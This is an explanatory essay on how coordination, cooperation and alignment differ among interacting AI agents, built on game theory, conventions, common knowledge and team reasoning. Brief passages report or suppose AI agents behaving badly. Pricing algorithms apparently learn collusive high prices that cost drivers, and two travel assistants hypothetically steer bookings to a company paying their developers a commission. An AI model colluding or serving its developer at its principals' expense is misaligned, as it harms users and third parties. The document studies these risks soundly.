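# Coordination and alignment among interacting AI agents: what the terms mean and how they relate

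## The words and the games needed to compare them

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, or agents, act at the same time and affect one another's results. The agents may be warehouse robots, trading programs or, increasingly, language-model agents, which use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks for someone. Researchers often use "coordination", "cooperation" and "alignment" interchangeably to describe how agents get along, but the words name different things, and a group of agents can easily have one without another.

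Suppose two friends want to travel together and each leaves the arrangements to an AI assistant. One assistant books the flights and the other books the hotel. Saying that the assistants coordinate describes their actions, such as booking hotel nights that match the flight dates. Saying that they cooperate describes the result when interests may conflict. One friend wants a cheap trip and the other a comfortable one, but the assistants still arrive at a plan that both friends prefer to travelling alone. Saying that the assistants are aligned describes what they want, regardless of what they do, and is ambiguous. It can mean that each assistant wants what its own friend wants, or that the two assistants would rank the possible trips in the same order.

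Two assistants that rank every trip identically will still fail to coordinate if they cannot exchange messages and guess different weeks. Two assistants with opposite tastes in hotels can still match the dates, since a room without a flight is no use to either. Two assistants can also work together smoothly at their friends' expense, for instance by steering both bookings to a company that pays the assistants' developers a commission.

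Such cases now arise in practice. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents are increasingly used in applications where they must coordinate with other developers' agents. An agent in that position cannot assume that its partner has the same goal, and even a partner with the same goal may pursue it differently.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, has exact terms for all this. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a full plan of what to do. In a game with a single move, it is either a choice of move or a set of probabilities for choosing among the moves (a mixed strategy). A payoff, or utility, is a number for how good an outcome is by one player's own preferences. Those preferences need not be selfish. If an assistant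 cares only about its user's comfort, its payoffs rise and fall with that comfort.

Write uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the payoff of player i when it plays strategy sᵢ and the others play s₋ᵢ. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against one particular choice of strategies by the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, here written e, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest:

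uᵢ(eᵢ, e₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, e₋ᵢ), for every player i and every strategy sᵢ open to it.

No player can then gain by changing only its own strategy. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good for anyone.

Welfare, the sum or average of the players' payoffs, measures how good an outcome is for the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong among AI agents, points out that welfare in this sense measures how far the members of a group achieve their objectives, which may have little to do with their wellbeing. Adding payoffs also assumes that one player's unit of payoff is worth as much as another's. The Pareto frontier provides a weaker standard that avoids this assumption. An outcome lies on the frontier if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off.

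Games differ in how far the players' payoffs agree. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players, one's gain equals the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly broader category than common-payoff games, called pure common interest, in which an increase in one agent's payoff always goes with an increase in the others'. The agents' payoffs may differ as long as they all rank the outcomes the same way.

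Hammond and colleagues reserve "common interest" for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, such as teammates who win or lose together. Two agents that each want to win the same prize may seem to want "the same thing", but they are rivals because their preferences are symmetric rather than identical.

Most situations are mixed. Dafoe and colleagues cite a count of the games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Of the 144 such games, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, describes virtually all dealings between people as mixed-motive, including those within families and sports teams. Two people rarely share exactly the same objectives, as Hammond and colleagues note, but a designer can give two AI agents the same one.

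### Four small games

Four two-player games are enough to keep the words apart. In each table the first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row, and the second that of the player who chooses the column. Both choose at once, without talking. The simplest is Hi-Lo:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-payoff game, and both players like (A, A) best. If each expects the other to choose A, then A is the best response, so (A, A) is a Nash equilibrium. By the same reasoning, (B, B) is also one, with half the welfare. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. Although their interests don't conflict, the players face equilibrium selection, the problem of all settling on the same equilibrium when there are several.

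Battle of the Sexes, which traditionally features a couple choosing between two evenings out, adds a mild quarrel:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

One of the Foundation's exercises has the same structure. Two friends want to meet in town but cannot communicate, and they prefer slightly different places. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria on the Pareto frontier, and welfare is 3 in each, so neither player can argue that their favourite is better for the group. In the mixed equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get from meeting at the other's favourite place.

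The Prisoner's Dilemma moves the trouble elsewhere:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, with a welfare of 2, compared with 4 under mutual cooperation. Each player knows that the other will defect, but knowing this does not help them get a better outcome.

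Matching Pennies, finally, is zero-sum. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, one player would rather have chosen differently, so no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, for an expected payoff of zero. No joint gain is possible. But in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Hammond and colleagues observe that this lets designers build very strong players without taking the other side into account. The good equilibrium of Hi-Lo offers no such guarantee, because a player who chooses A gets 2 or nothing, depending on the partner's choice.

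### What writers have meant by coordination and cooperation

The broadest well-known definition of coordination comes from the study of organisations and computer systems. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines it as "managing dependencies between activities". For example, three workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, keep to slots fixed in advance, let a manager decide, or bid for it. All four arrangements are coordination, including bidding, where the workers compete, because the definition does not require the people involved to want the same thing. On this view, cooperation and competition are both forms of coordination. Malone and Crowston add in a footnote that cooperation usually implies shared goals.

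*Toward an Interdisciplinary Theory of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1991), an earlier version of the theory, is more explicit that the goal may be an observer's. Activities can be coordinated well or badly only with respect to some purpose, and the overall goals "may or may not be held by the actors themselves". For example, two designers may disagree bitterly about a product while a manager judges their joint work by the quality of the result. The 1991 paper also does not require more than one actor, so a single cook who gets several dishes to the table on time is coordinating.

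Not everyone would accept this. The 1994 survey has an appendix of ten earlier definitions, which do not all cover the same things. One defines coordination as the joint effort of independent actors towards "mutually defined goals", which would exclude the workers bidding against each other. Another defines it as the operation of complex systems made up of components, which would exclude very little.

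"Cooperation" has wandered further. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, works with what the paper calls cooperative games, in which the agents "share the same utility function". Cooperation here is a property of the payoffs, settled before anybody moves, and coordination is the problem that remains. Boutilier considers imposed conventions and learning as ways to solve it. In a later paper Boutilier called such systems "fully cooperative" and assumed that their agents have no reason to deliberate strategically. (Game theorists have yet another use for the phrase. "Cooperative game theory" studies how a group should divide the gains from a joint project.)

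Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used "cooperation" in a different sense, to mean sharing information. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards, and Tan's learners were hunters on a grid, chasing prey that moved at random. Cooperating hunters could tell each other what they saw, share episodes (records of what they had seen, done and earned), or pool the policies they had learned. In two of the three case studies, one hunter could catch prey alone and only the hunter that made the capture got the reward, so the hunters' payoffs were not identical. Sharing episodes or policies made the hunters learn faster but didn't improve their final performance. Sharing sightings sometimes hurt, because the extra information interfered with training when the hunters could see only a short way, so cooperation in Tan's sense can leave agents worse off.

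In *The Link Between Agent Coordination and Cooperation*, Consoli, Tweedale and Jain (2006) follow Malone and Crowston on coordination but define cooperation in terms of choice, as the process by which an agent voluntarily enters a relationship with another to achieve a goal that derives from the system. Dafoe and colleagues focus on the result, describing cooperation problems as ones in which agents seek ways to improve their joint welfare.

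Applying the four definitions of cooperation to two cases in which the players have no contact shows how much these differences matter.

| Source | Hi-Lo: one player picks A, the other B | Prisoner's Dilemma: both pick "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| Boutilier | Cooperative: the payoffs are identical | Not cooperative: the payoffs differ |
| Tan | Not cooperative: no information passes | Not cooperative: no information passes |
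| Consoli and colleagues | Not cooperative: no relationship exists | Not cooperative: no relationship exists |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Failed cooperation: the players miss the joint gain | Successful cooperation: both beat mutual defection |

Boutilier's usage and that of Dafoe and colleagues give opposite answers in both columns, so applying a result about "cooperative agents" from one literature to the other can reverse its meaning.

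### Why coordinated behaviour is weak evidence of shared values

Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, survey much of this disorder and argue that it does practical harm. They worry that an observer who sees agents' actions fit together will conclude that the agents are cooperating, and then that they have good values or share ours. The second inference arises because cooperation among humans has moral overtones and often means giving something up for others. Neither conclusion follows. Agents in the standard benchmarks for cooperative learning maximise a shared score, and nobody has checked whether the score is worth maximising.

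One of their examples is a group of harvesting robots that clear a field together without colliding. This looks like teamwork, but the robots may just be following paths that a programmer laid out so they never cross, unable to notice one another or to adjust if one breaks down. Similarly, self-driving cars at a four-way stop could look the same to an observer whether they follow fixed traffic rules or actively work out when to yield. The difference would show only when something unusual happened, which is when a mistaken belief about the system would do the most harm.

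The argument is conceptual, and Nandi and Eliott do not measure how often people make the slide. They cite a 2022 experimental study by Langer and colleagues on how the choice of terms for an algorithmic system can bias people's judgement of it, which makes the worry plausible. Newer evidence also suggests that agents' actions can fit together without the agents considering a partner. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), language-model agents that had not been told of anyone else's existence read a partner's intermediate result from a memory store, which their instructions described as a convenience for themselves. Someone who saw only the record of reads and writes might well call this collaboration, but the agents are unlikely to have been trying to help the partner. The opposite error is also possible, since *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination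 in Language Agents* (2026) reports that local cooperative actions do not necessarily lead to sustained coordination.

Nandi and Eliott offer no definitions of their own and say that several disciplines should develop them together. They may be right, but comparing games and experiments in the meantime requires some definitions. From here on, coordination means agents fitting their actions together when the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. This is close to Malone and Crowston's definition, but it excludes a cook working alone. Cooperation means agents reaching outcomes that are good for the group although their interests may partly conflict, which is close to the definition used by Dafoe and colleagues. Both definitions deliberately leave out motives. Some theories of teamwork also require a joint intention, which is a commitment the partners share, and that requirement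 is easier to discuss if the definition of cooperation doesn't already include it.

### Aligned with whom?

In most writing about AI, "alignment" concerns an agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) connects this with what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates authority to an agent whose actions do not always serve that person's interests. Agent-principal alignment is the degree to which the agent's preferences match the principal's, and agent-agent alignment is the degree to which several agents' preferences match one another.

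Dafoe and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination problems. A vertical problem has a clear principal, whose wishes take priority over the machine's, while a horizontal one has several principals, all of whose preferences count. Work on AI alignment is mostly vertical. Cooperative AI, the field they want to build, is mainly horizontal and takes the agents' basic preferences as given. Their use of "coordination" covers more than fitting actions together, since the vertical problem is largely about getting the machine to have the right preferences. When vertical alignment succeeds, they say, the human and the machine have pure common interest. The pair is then in something like Hi-Lo, where they can still fail to match their actions.

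Vertical alignment, between each agent and its principal, does not guarantee horizontal alignment between the agents. Suppose two human principals face the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each delegates the choice to an agent that has adopted its principal's payoffs exactly. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, yet both agents defect and each principal gets 1. If both agents instead receive the sum of the two principals' payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each agent, a single defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and each principal gets 2. The agents are now perfectly aligned with each other, but neither is perfectly aligned with its own principal, who would most prefer to defect while the other side cooperates.

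Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study settings of this kind, in which several principals delegate to agents that then deal with one another. They separate problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation, between agents. Each can come from a mismatch of preferences or from a lack of competence. The two travel assistants can illustrate all four combinations:

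| | Alignment: are the preferences similar? | Capabilities: can the players act on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Control (agent and principal) | The friend wants comfort and the assistant wants a bargain | The assistant wants what the friend wants, but books the wrong airport |
| Cooperation (agent and agent) | The assistants want different trips | The assistants want the same trip, but book different weeks |

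Sourbut and colleagues also propose ways to estimate these quantities from limited observations, which requires a numerical measure of how closely two sets of preferences agree.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' objectives agree. When cooperation is desirable, the failure is miscoordination if the objectives are the same or nearly the same, and conflict if they only partly overlap. When agents cooperate but should not, the failure is collusion. If their objectives are completely opposed, as in Matching Pennies, not cooperating doesn't count as a failure, because no joint gain is available.

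A driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on American driving conventions, where cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised copies. Both models had the same goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, and each followed a sensible rule. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the pair did worse because its two copies were trained on conflicting conventions, not because either drove badly.

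"Conflict" has an unusually wide meaning in this scheme. It covers any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, whether or not anybody is hostile. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, and so does overuse of a common resource. In a 2024 test of 15 language models that shared fisheries, pastures and rights to pollute, even the most advanced models sustained the resource only 54% of the time. The scheme also counts it as conflict when two friends in Battle of the Sexes wait for each other in different places, although most people would call that a failure to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues make the distinction less strict by allowing that miscoordination can occur where interests are largely, if not entirely, common. They measure miscoordination by how far agents fall short of the best outcome, so two Hi-Lo players who both choose B have miscoordinated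 to some extent, even though they have matched their actions and reached an equilibrium.

Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on how it affects people who are not in the payoff table. Suppose the two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma are petrol stations, "cooperate" means keeping the price high, and "defect" means undercutting the other. Mutual cooperation is still the best outcome for the pair, but drivers pay more for petrol. Something like this seems to have happened in Germany after 2017, when many stations adopted pricing algorithms that adjust to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding by Assad and colleagues that margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and take it as strong evidence that the algorithms had become collusive as they adapted. Developers need not intend this, since a learning program may learn to keep prices high because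 that is profitable.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect conflict and collusion to become rarer, and these may get worse, because the agents' objectives work against the outcome other people want. For example, more capable pricing programs would probably find the high price sooner.

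## How agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate

Better reasoning may make miscoordination rarer, as Hammond and colleagues expect, but it can't prevent it entirely. Two perfectly rational players can want exactly the same thing, know everything about the game, and still have no valid argument that leads them to its best outcome. They need to share something besides their preferences, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several candidates.

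### Why best responses do not settle Hi-Lo

Suppose a player in Hi-Lo thinks their partner will choose A with probability p. The payoff is 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, so the player's expected payoff is 2p from choosing A and 1 − p from choosing B. A is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1/3.

That threshold is low, but nothing in the game guarantees that p exceeds it. The partner is in the same position and will choose A only if they think the first player is likely enough to do so. What the partner thinks depends on what they believe the first player expects of them, and so on without end. If both players expect A at every step, their expectations support one another and both choose A, but the same is true of B. Gold and Colman (2018) call this a vicious circle in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. The usual assumptions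 are that both players maximise their expected payoff and that this is common ground between them. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency* that these assumptions imply only that each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other, and those beliefs could favour either move.

Even when one outcome is much better for both players, each player's best choice still depends on what they expect the other to do. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes an example from the economist Michael Bacharach in which two people receive £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and otherwise nothing. A is the better choice if the probability that the partner will click on A is above 1/101, and hardly anyone would hesitate. But a player who was sure that their partner would click on B should also click on B, and the payoffs and the players' rationality do not rule that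 belief out.

People coordinate easily in Hi-Lo. *Testing team reasoning* reports that the experimental evidence is thin but confirms that virtually everyone chooses the better option. Hi-Lo is therefore mainly a problem for the theory, but it becomes a practical problem for anyone who builds an agent on the theory's assumptions, because the agent will lack whatever leads people to choose the better option.

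Several simple ways to justify choosing A fail. A player who can't predict the partner's move might treat both moves as equally likely, which gives A an expected payoff of 1 and B an expected payoff of 1/2. But the partner can reason the same way and will then certainly choose A, which contradicts the assumption that both moves are equally likely. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who wrote the standard theory of equilibrium selection, simply added a rule that rational players choose an equilibrium that is best for everyone if one exists. They admitted it was a stopgap, and Harsanyi later abandoned it.

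Caring more about the other player doesn't help either. Gold and Colman consider players who each maximise a weighted average of their own payoff and their partner's. In Hi-Lo, both players receive the same payoff in every cell, so changing the weights doesn't change the average. Complete egoists and complete altruists therefore face the same payoff table, and agent-agent alignment is already perfect.

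Some games don't even have a single best equilibrium to aim for. If two people want to meet at either of two restaurants and like both equally, under Harsanyi and Selten's theory each chooses at random, and they miss each other half the time, though people usually do better than that.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a friend in New York City on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most answered noon at Grand Central Station. Meeting there at noon is no better than meeting at a library at three o'clock, but it stands out, and each person could expect the other to notice that. Such an option is called a focal point.

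A focal point is an option that people expect others to choose, which may not be their own favourite. In a 1990 experiment, Judith Mehta and colleagues asked people to name a year, and many gave the year of their birth. When the researchers offered payment for matching an anonymous partner's answer, most people named 1990, a year that would also occur to a stranger.

Focal points can be weak. Schelling had pairs of people name heads or tails, with a prize for matching. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other. Two people drawn at random, one from each group, would match about 58% of the time, which is not much better than tossing coins.

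To use a focal point, the same option must stand out to both agents, and each must expect the other to choose it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that the second requirement makes the reasoning circular again. Noticing that an option is conspicuous gives a player no reason to choose it unless the partner will choose it too, and the partner has the same doubt. Focal points therefore seem better at explaining how people coordinate than at showing that rational players must. They also depend on the agents' backgrounds. The obvious side to pull over to was different for the two driving models because they were trained on different countries' conventions.

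### Conventions and signals

Precedent is one thing that can make an option stand out. The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in 1969 to define a convention, which is roughly an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem that keeps itself going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition in full. It concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation, such as drivers keeping to the right when they meet. The regularity is a convention if the following conditions hold and the members have common knowledge that they do:

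1. Everyone conforms. All the drivers keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Each driver counts on oncoming cars to keep right.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. The drivers all want to avoid a crash, and none cares much which side they use.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. If the other drivers keep right, each driver wants to keep right too, and wants any lone exception to fall into line.
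5. Some incompatible regularity would have served, in that everyone would prefer universal conformity to it if at least all but one conformed. Keeping left is the obvious candidate.

Lewis eventually relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Lewis's conventions are more than Nash equilibria because everyone must also prefer universal conformity. Consider two people who both claim something valuable. In Gold and Sugden's numbers, they get 2 each if they share it. If one demands everything and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0, and if both demand everything, they fight and get −5 each. Suppose the rule is that whoever already holds the thing keeps it and the other backs down. This is an equilibrium, because the holder prefers 3 to 2 and the other prefers 0 to −5. But each would rather that the other always backed down, so the rule fails Lewis's test. The economist Robert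 Sugden drops that condition and counts the rule as a convention. This affects how coordination relates to alignment, because Lewis's conventions exist only among agents whose interests largely agree, while Sugden's can also regulate rivals.

Agents whose interests agree can still settle on a poor convention. A population that always chooses B in Hi-Lo can satisfy every one of Lewis's conditions. Everyone expects B, everyone wants the others to stick to B as long as nearly all of them do, and A could have been the convention instead. They would all be better off if everyone switched to A, but nobody gains by switching alone.

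Lewis thought that conventions begin by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out, and that precedent then strengthens them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argues that conventions don't need any option to stand out. In his models, behaviour that does well spreads through a population, and early accidents determine which convention takes hold. Trained agents can likewise pick up conventions by trial and error. Sugden replies that learning from the past already requires something in common. Suppose a partner has chosen A in every round so far. "Always choose A" fits this record, and so does "choose A until today and B afterwards". Two players who learn from the same record but extend it differently will fail to coordinate.

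Agents that coordinate by sending messages also have to agree on what the messages mean. Lewis illustrated this with a story from the American War of Independence. A sexton can see whether the British troops are staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs no lantern, one lantern or two in the belfry, and Paul Revere acts on the signal. Both men want Revere to respond correctly. There are six ways to match the three signals to the three situations, and all six work if Revere reads the lanterns as the sexton intends. If one lantern means "by land" to the sexton and "by sea" to Revere, Revere warns of the wrong route even though each man followed his own code correctly.

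A signalling game also has equilibria in which the signals carry no information. If the sexton hangs one lantern every night whatever the troops do, Revere does best to ignore the belfry, and if Revere ignores the belfry, the sexton gains nothing by varying the lanterns. The two need a shared code, which is itself a convention. Two travel assistants that write to each other in English already share most of a code, though "the first weekend in May" can still mean two different weekends when the first of the month is a Sunday.

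### A coin that both players can see

In Battle of the Sexes, either meeting place favours one player. Randomising separately is fair, but the players often end up in different places. They can avoid both problems by agreeing to watch the same coin toss and go to A on heads and B on tails. Each player's expected payoff is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

| Arrangement | Row player | Column player | How often they meet |
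|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1 | Always |
| Always B | 1 | 2 | Always |
| Each randomises separately | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4 times in 9 |
| Both follow one coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | Always |

Neither player gains by ignoring the coin. When it lands heads, the column player would prefer B, but the row player is going to A, and going to B alone is worth nothing. Robert Aumann, the game theorist who introduced the idea, called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. In general, some device gives each player a recommendation, and no player can do better by departing from it as long as the others follow theirs. The coin arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because in a Nash equilibrium the players' random choices must be independent. A traffic light works the same way as the coin, and Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have argued that conventions in general are correlated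 equilibria.

Welfare is 3 whether the players follow the coin or always go to A. But following the coin makes the result fair, which may matter a good deal to two agents whose principals have different tastes. The players must both see the coin and read it the same way. If one takes heads to mean A and the other takes heads to mean B, they never meet, and would do better to go back to randomising separately.

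### Common knowledge and the coordinated attack

Lewis's definition requires common knowledge, which is stronger than everybody knowing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think nobody else knows. If one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know, and know that they all know that, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows the fact φ". E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and Eᵏφ repeats "everyone knows" k times. The group has common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, if Eᵏφ is true for every k from 1 upwards.

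Their central example is a puzzle from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn". Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that it has, so A won't attack. General B therefore sends back an acknowledgement. But B doesn't know whether that has arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so A must acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan. After the second, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so the generals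 cannot attack even if every message gets through.

Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack if messages can be lost. Suppose some scheme did, and let n be the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. It can't be zero, because B would then know nothing of the plan. The general who sends the nth message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since under the scheme neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the nth message is lost. So n − 1 delivered messages would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

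The same work shows that if a scheme guarantees that the generals attack together, they have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. *Common knowledge revisited* summarises the work's result that, where messages may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without it. Halpern and Moses were writing about computer networks, and they conclude that practical networks cannot, strictly speaking, attain common knowledge. Processors that draw all their knowledge from one shared memory are an exception, because whatever one of them knows, they all know, and they all know that they all know it, and so on. Designers can also build in common knowledge beforehand, as information that every processor is sure to have because it is part of the system.

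How much this matters depends on whether the agents need a guarantee. Suppose the messenger gets lost one time in ten. General A could send one message and attack regardless, with B attacking if the message arrives. A would then attack alone one time in ten, which isn't allowed in the puzzle but would be an acceptable risk in many real tasks. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states of knowledge that networks can often reach, which are enough for agents to act within a fixed time of one another, or for all of them to act eventually. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that simple models of the coordinated attack go wrong because they predict no coordination even when coordinating would be rational. Lederman proposes dropping the assumption that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality. The impossibility proof still holds for agents that require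 certainty, but it poorly predicts what sensible agents will do.

### When the better equilibrium is risky

In Hi-Lo, a player who aims for the better equilibrium and misses loses no more than one who aims for the worse equilibrium and misses. The Stag Hunt removes that symmetry. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Aumann gave the game these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
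|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria. In one, both hunters hunt stag, which is the best outcome for each. In the other, both hunt hare. If a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 9p and hunting hare is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 7/8. A hunter who is 80% confident that the partner will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, and so should an equally confident partner, although both would rather have the stag. Harsanyi and Selten call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that hare is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either.

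Talking beforehand may not help. Aumann pointed out that even a hunter who plans to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag, because the hare hunter then gets 8 rather than the 7 each gets if both hunt hare. A hare hunter therefore has the same reason to promise "stag" as a hunter who means it, so the promise carries no information. This argument persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The argument depends on the difference between 8 and 7. If a hare hunter got 7 whatever the partner did, lying would gain the hunter nothing.

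Giving the hunters identical preferences makes hunting stag less risky, but they can still fail to coordinate on it. Suppose each hunter comes to care about the average of the two payoffs. If one hunts stag and the other hare, both now get 4 instead of 0 and 8, while the other two outcomes remain at 9 and 7. Stag is then the better choice if p is above 3/8, so each hunter needs much less confidence that the other will hunt stag. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. Gold and Colman observe that such a change can at most turn a Stag Hunt into a Hi-Lo.

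The Prisoner's Dilemma can also leave agents with a coordination problem after they are given the same goal. Giving both agents the sum of the payoffs solved the earlier example, but that result depends on the size of the payoffs. In Gold and Sugden's example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 8 and mutual defection gives each 6, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 0. If both agents care about the average, they get 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both defect and 5 when only one cooperates. Defecting is therefore still the best response to defecting. Aligning the agents has removed their conflict, but they still have to settle on one of two equilibria, mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

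### Asking "what should we do?"

Bacharach, Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold think the trouble in Hi-Lo comes from the question each player asks. In standard game theory, each player asks "what should I do?", and the answer always depends on what the partner will do. A player who reasons as a member of a team instead asks "what should we do?" In Hi-Lo, the answer is clearly that both should choose A, so the player chooses A.

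Gold and Sugden make the assumptions behind this reasoning explicit. In their sense, to identify with a group is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. The player starts from the premise that it is common knowledge between the two players that each identifies with the pair, that each wants to maximize the pair's payoff, and that only (A, A) does so. The player concludes "I should choose A." Because team reasoning treats the pair as the agent making the choice, this conclusion is not conditional on the partner choosing A, and the chain of expectations never starts. Altruism could not achieve this, because it changes what a player wants but the player still chooses alone.

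The theories differ on what happens when the partner may not be thinking in the same way. For Bacharach, seeing a game as a problem "for us" is a psychological event, like seeing a duck rather than a rabbit in the well-known drawing that can be either. Let ω be the chance that it happens to any one player, and take the Prisoner's Dilemma with averages of 8, 6 and 5. Suppose that players who think as "we" cooperate and the rest defect. The pair's expected average is then

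8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²,

which is more than the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above 1/2. A team reasoner should therefore cooperate when such thinking is common and defect when it is rare. With other payoffs, Bacharach's theory can tell a team reasoner to cooperate with a partner who will certainly defect, if the pair's total is higher that way.

Sugden rejects that result. On his account, team reasoners act on the group's objective only if they have reason to believe that the others will too. This looks circular, since each player's readiness depends on everyone else's. Gold and Sugden respond by comparing it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. Each country can ratify without waiting for the others, and is bound to act only once enough of them have ratified. Past behaviour can give people reason to believe that others will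 do their part. For example, people who live where strangers usually give directions have some reason to think that others accept the practice.

A more basic objection is that the theory assumes the group identification it needs. Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, points out that it leaves open whether an individual has any reason to join the team. The philosopher Susan Hurley had argued that there is one, because individuals can see that a group would bring about results they prefer to anything they could achieve alone. Browne finds this argument unsuccessful. Gold and Colman are also doubtful, because judging the group by an individual's goals already favours the individual's point of view. They suspect that any good argument for identifying with a group will be a moral one.

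The best reply is that standard game theory makes the same kind of assumption. Any reasoning from goals to actions must start with an agent who has those goals, and standard game theory assumes without argument that this agent is the individual. Gold and Sugden conclude that team reasoning is as coherent as best-response reasoning. That seems right, but it isn't enough to justify choosing A. The player must also believe that the partner is reasoning as part of the same team, and the payoffs alone do not establish this. A developer who builds both agents can have them reason as a team and let both know it. With a stranger's agent, team reasoning replaces doubt about the partner's move with doubt about how the partner reasons.

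### Expectations, intentions or matching behaviour

In all of these accounts, agents coordinate when they arrive at one of several combinations of actions that fit together, and their preferences alone may not determine which one. They settle on one using something else they share, whether a sense of what stands out, a precedent, a code, a coin toss or a way of reasoning. The accounts disagree about what mental states the agents must have.

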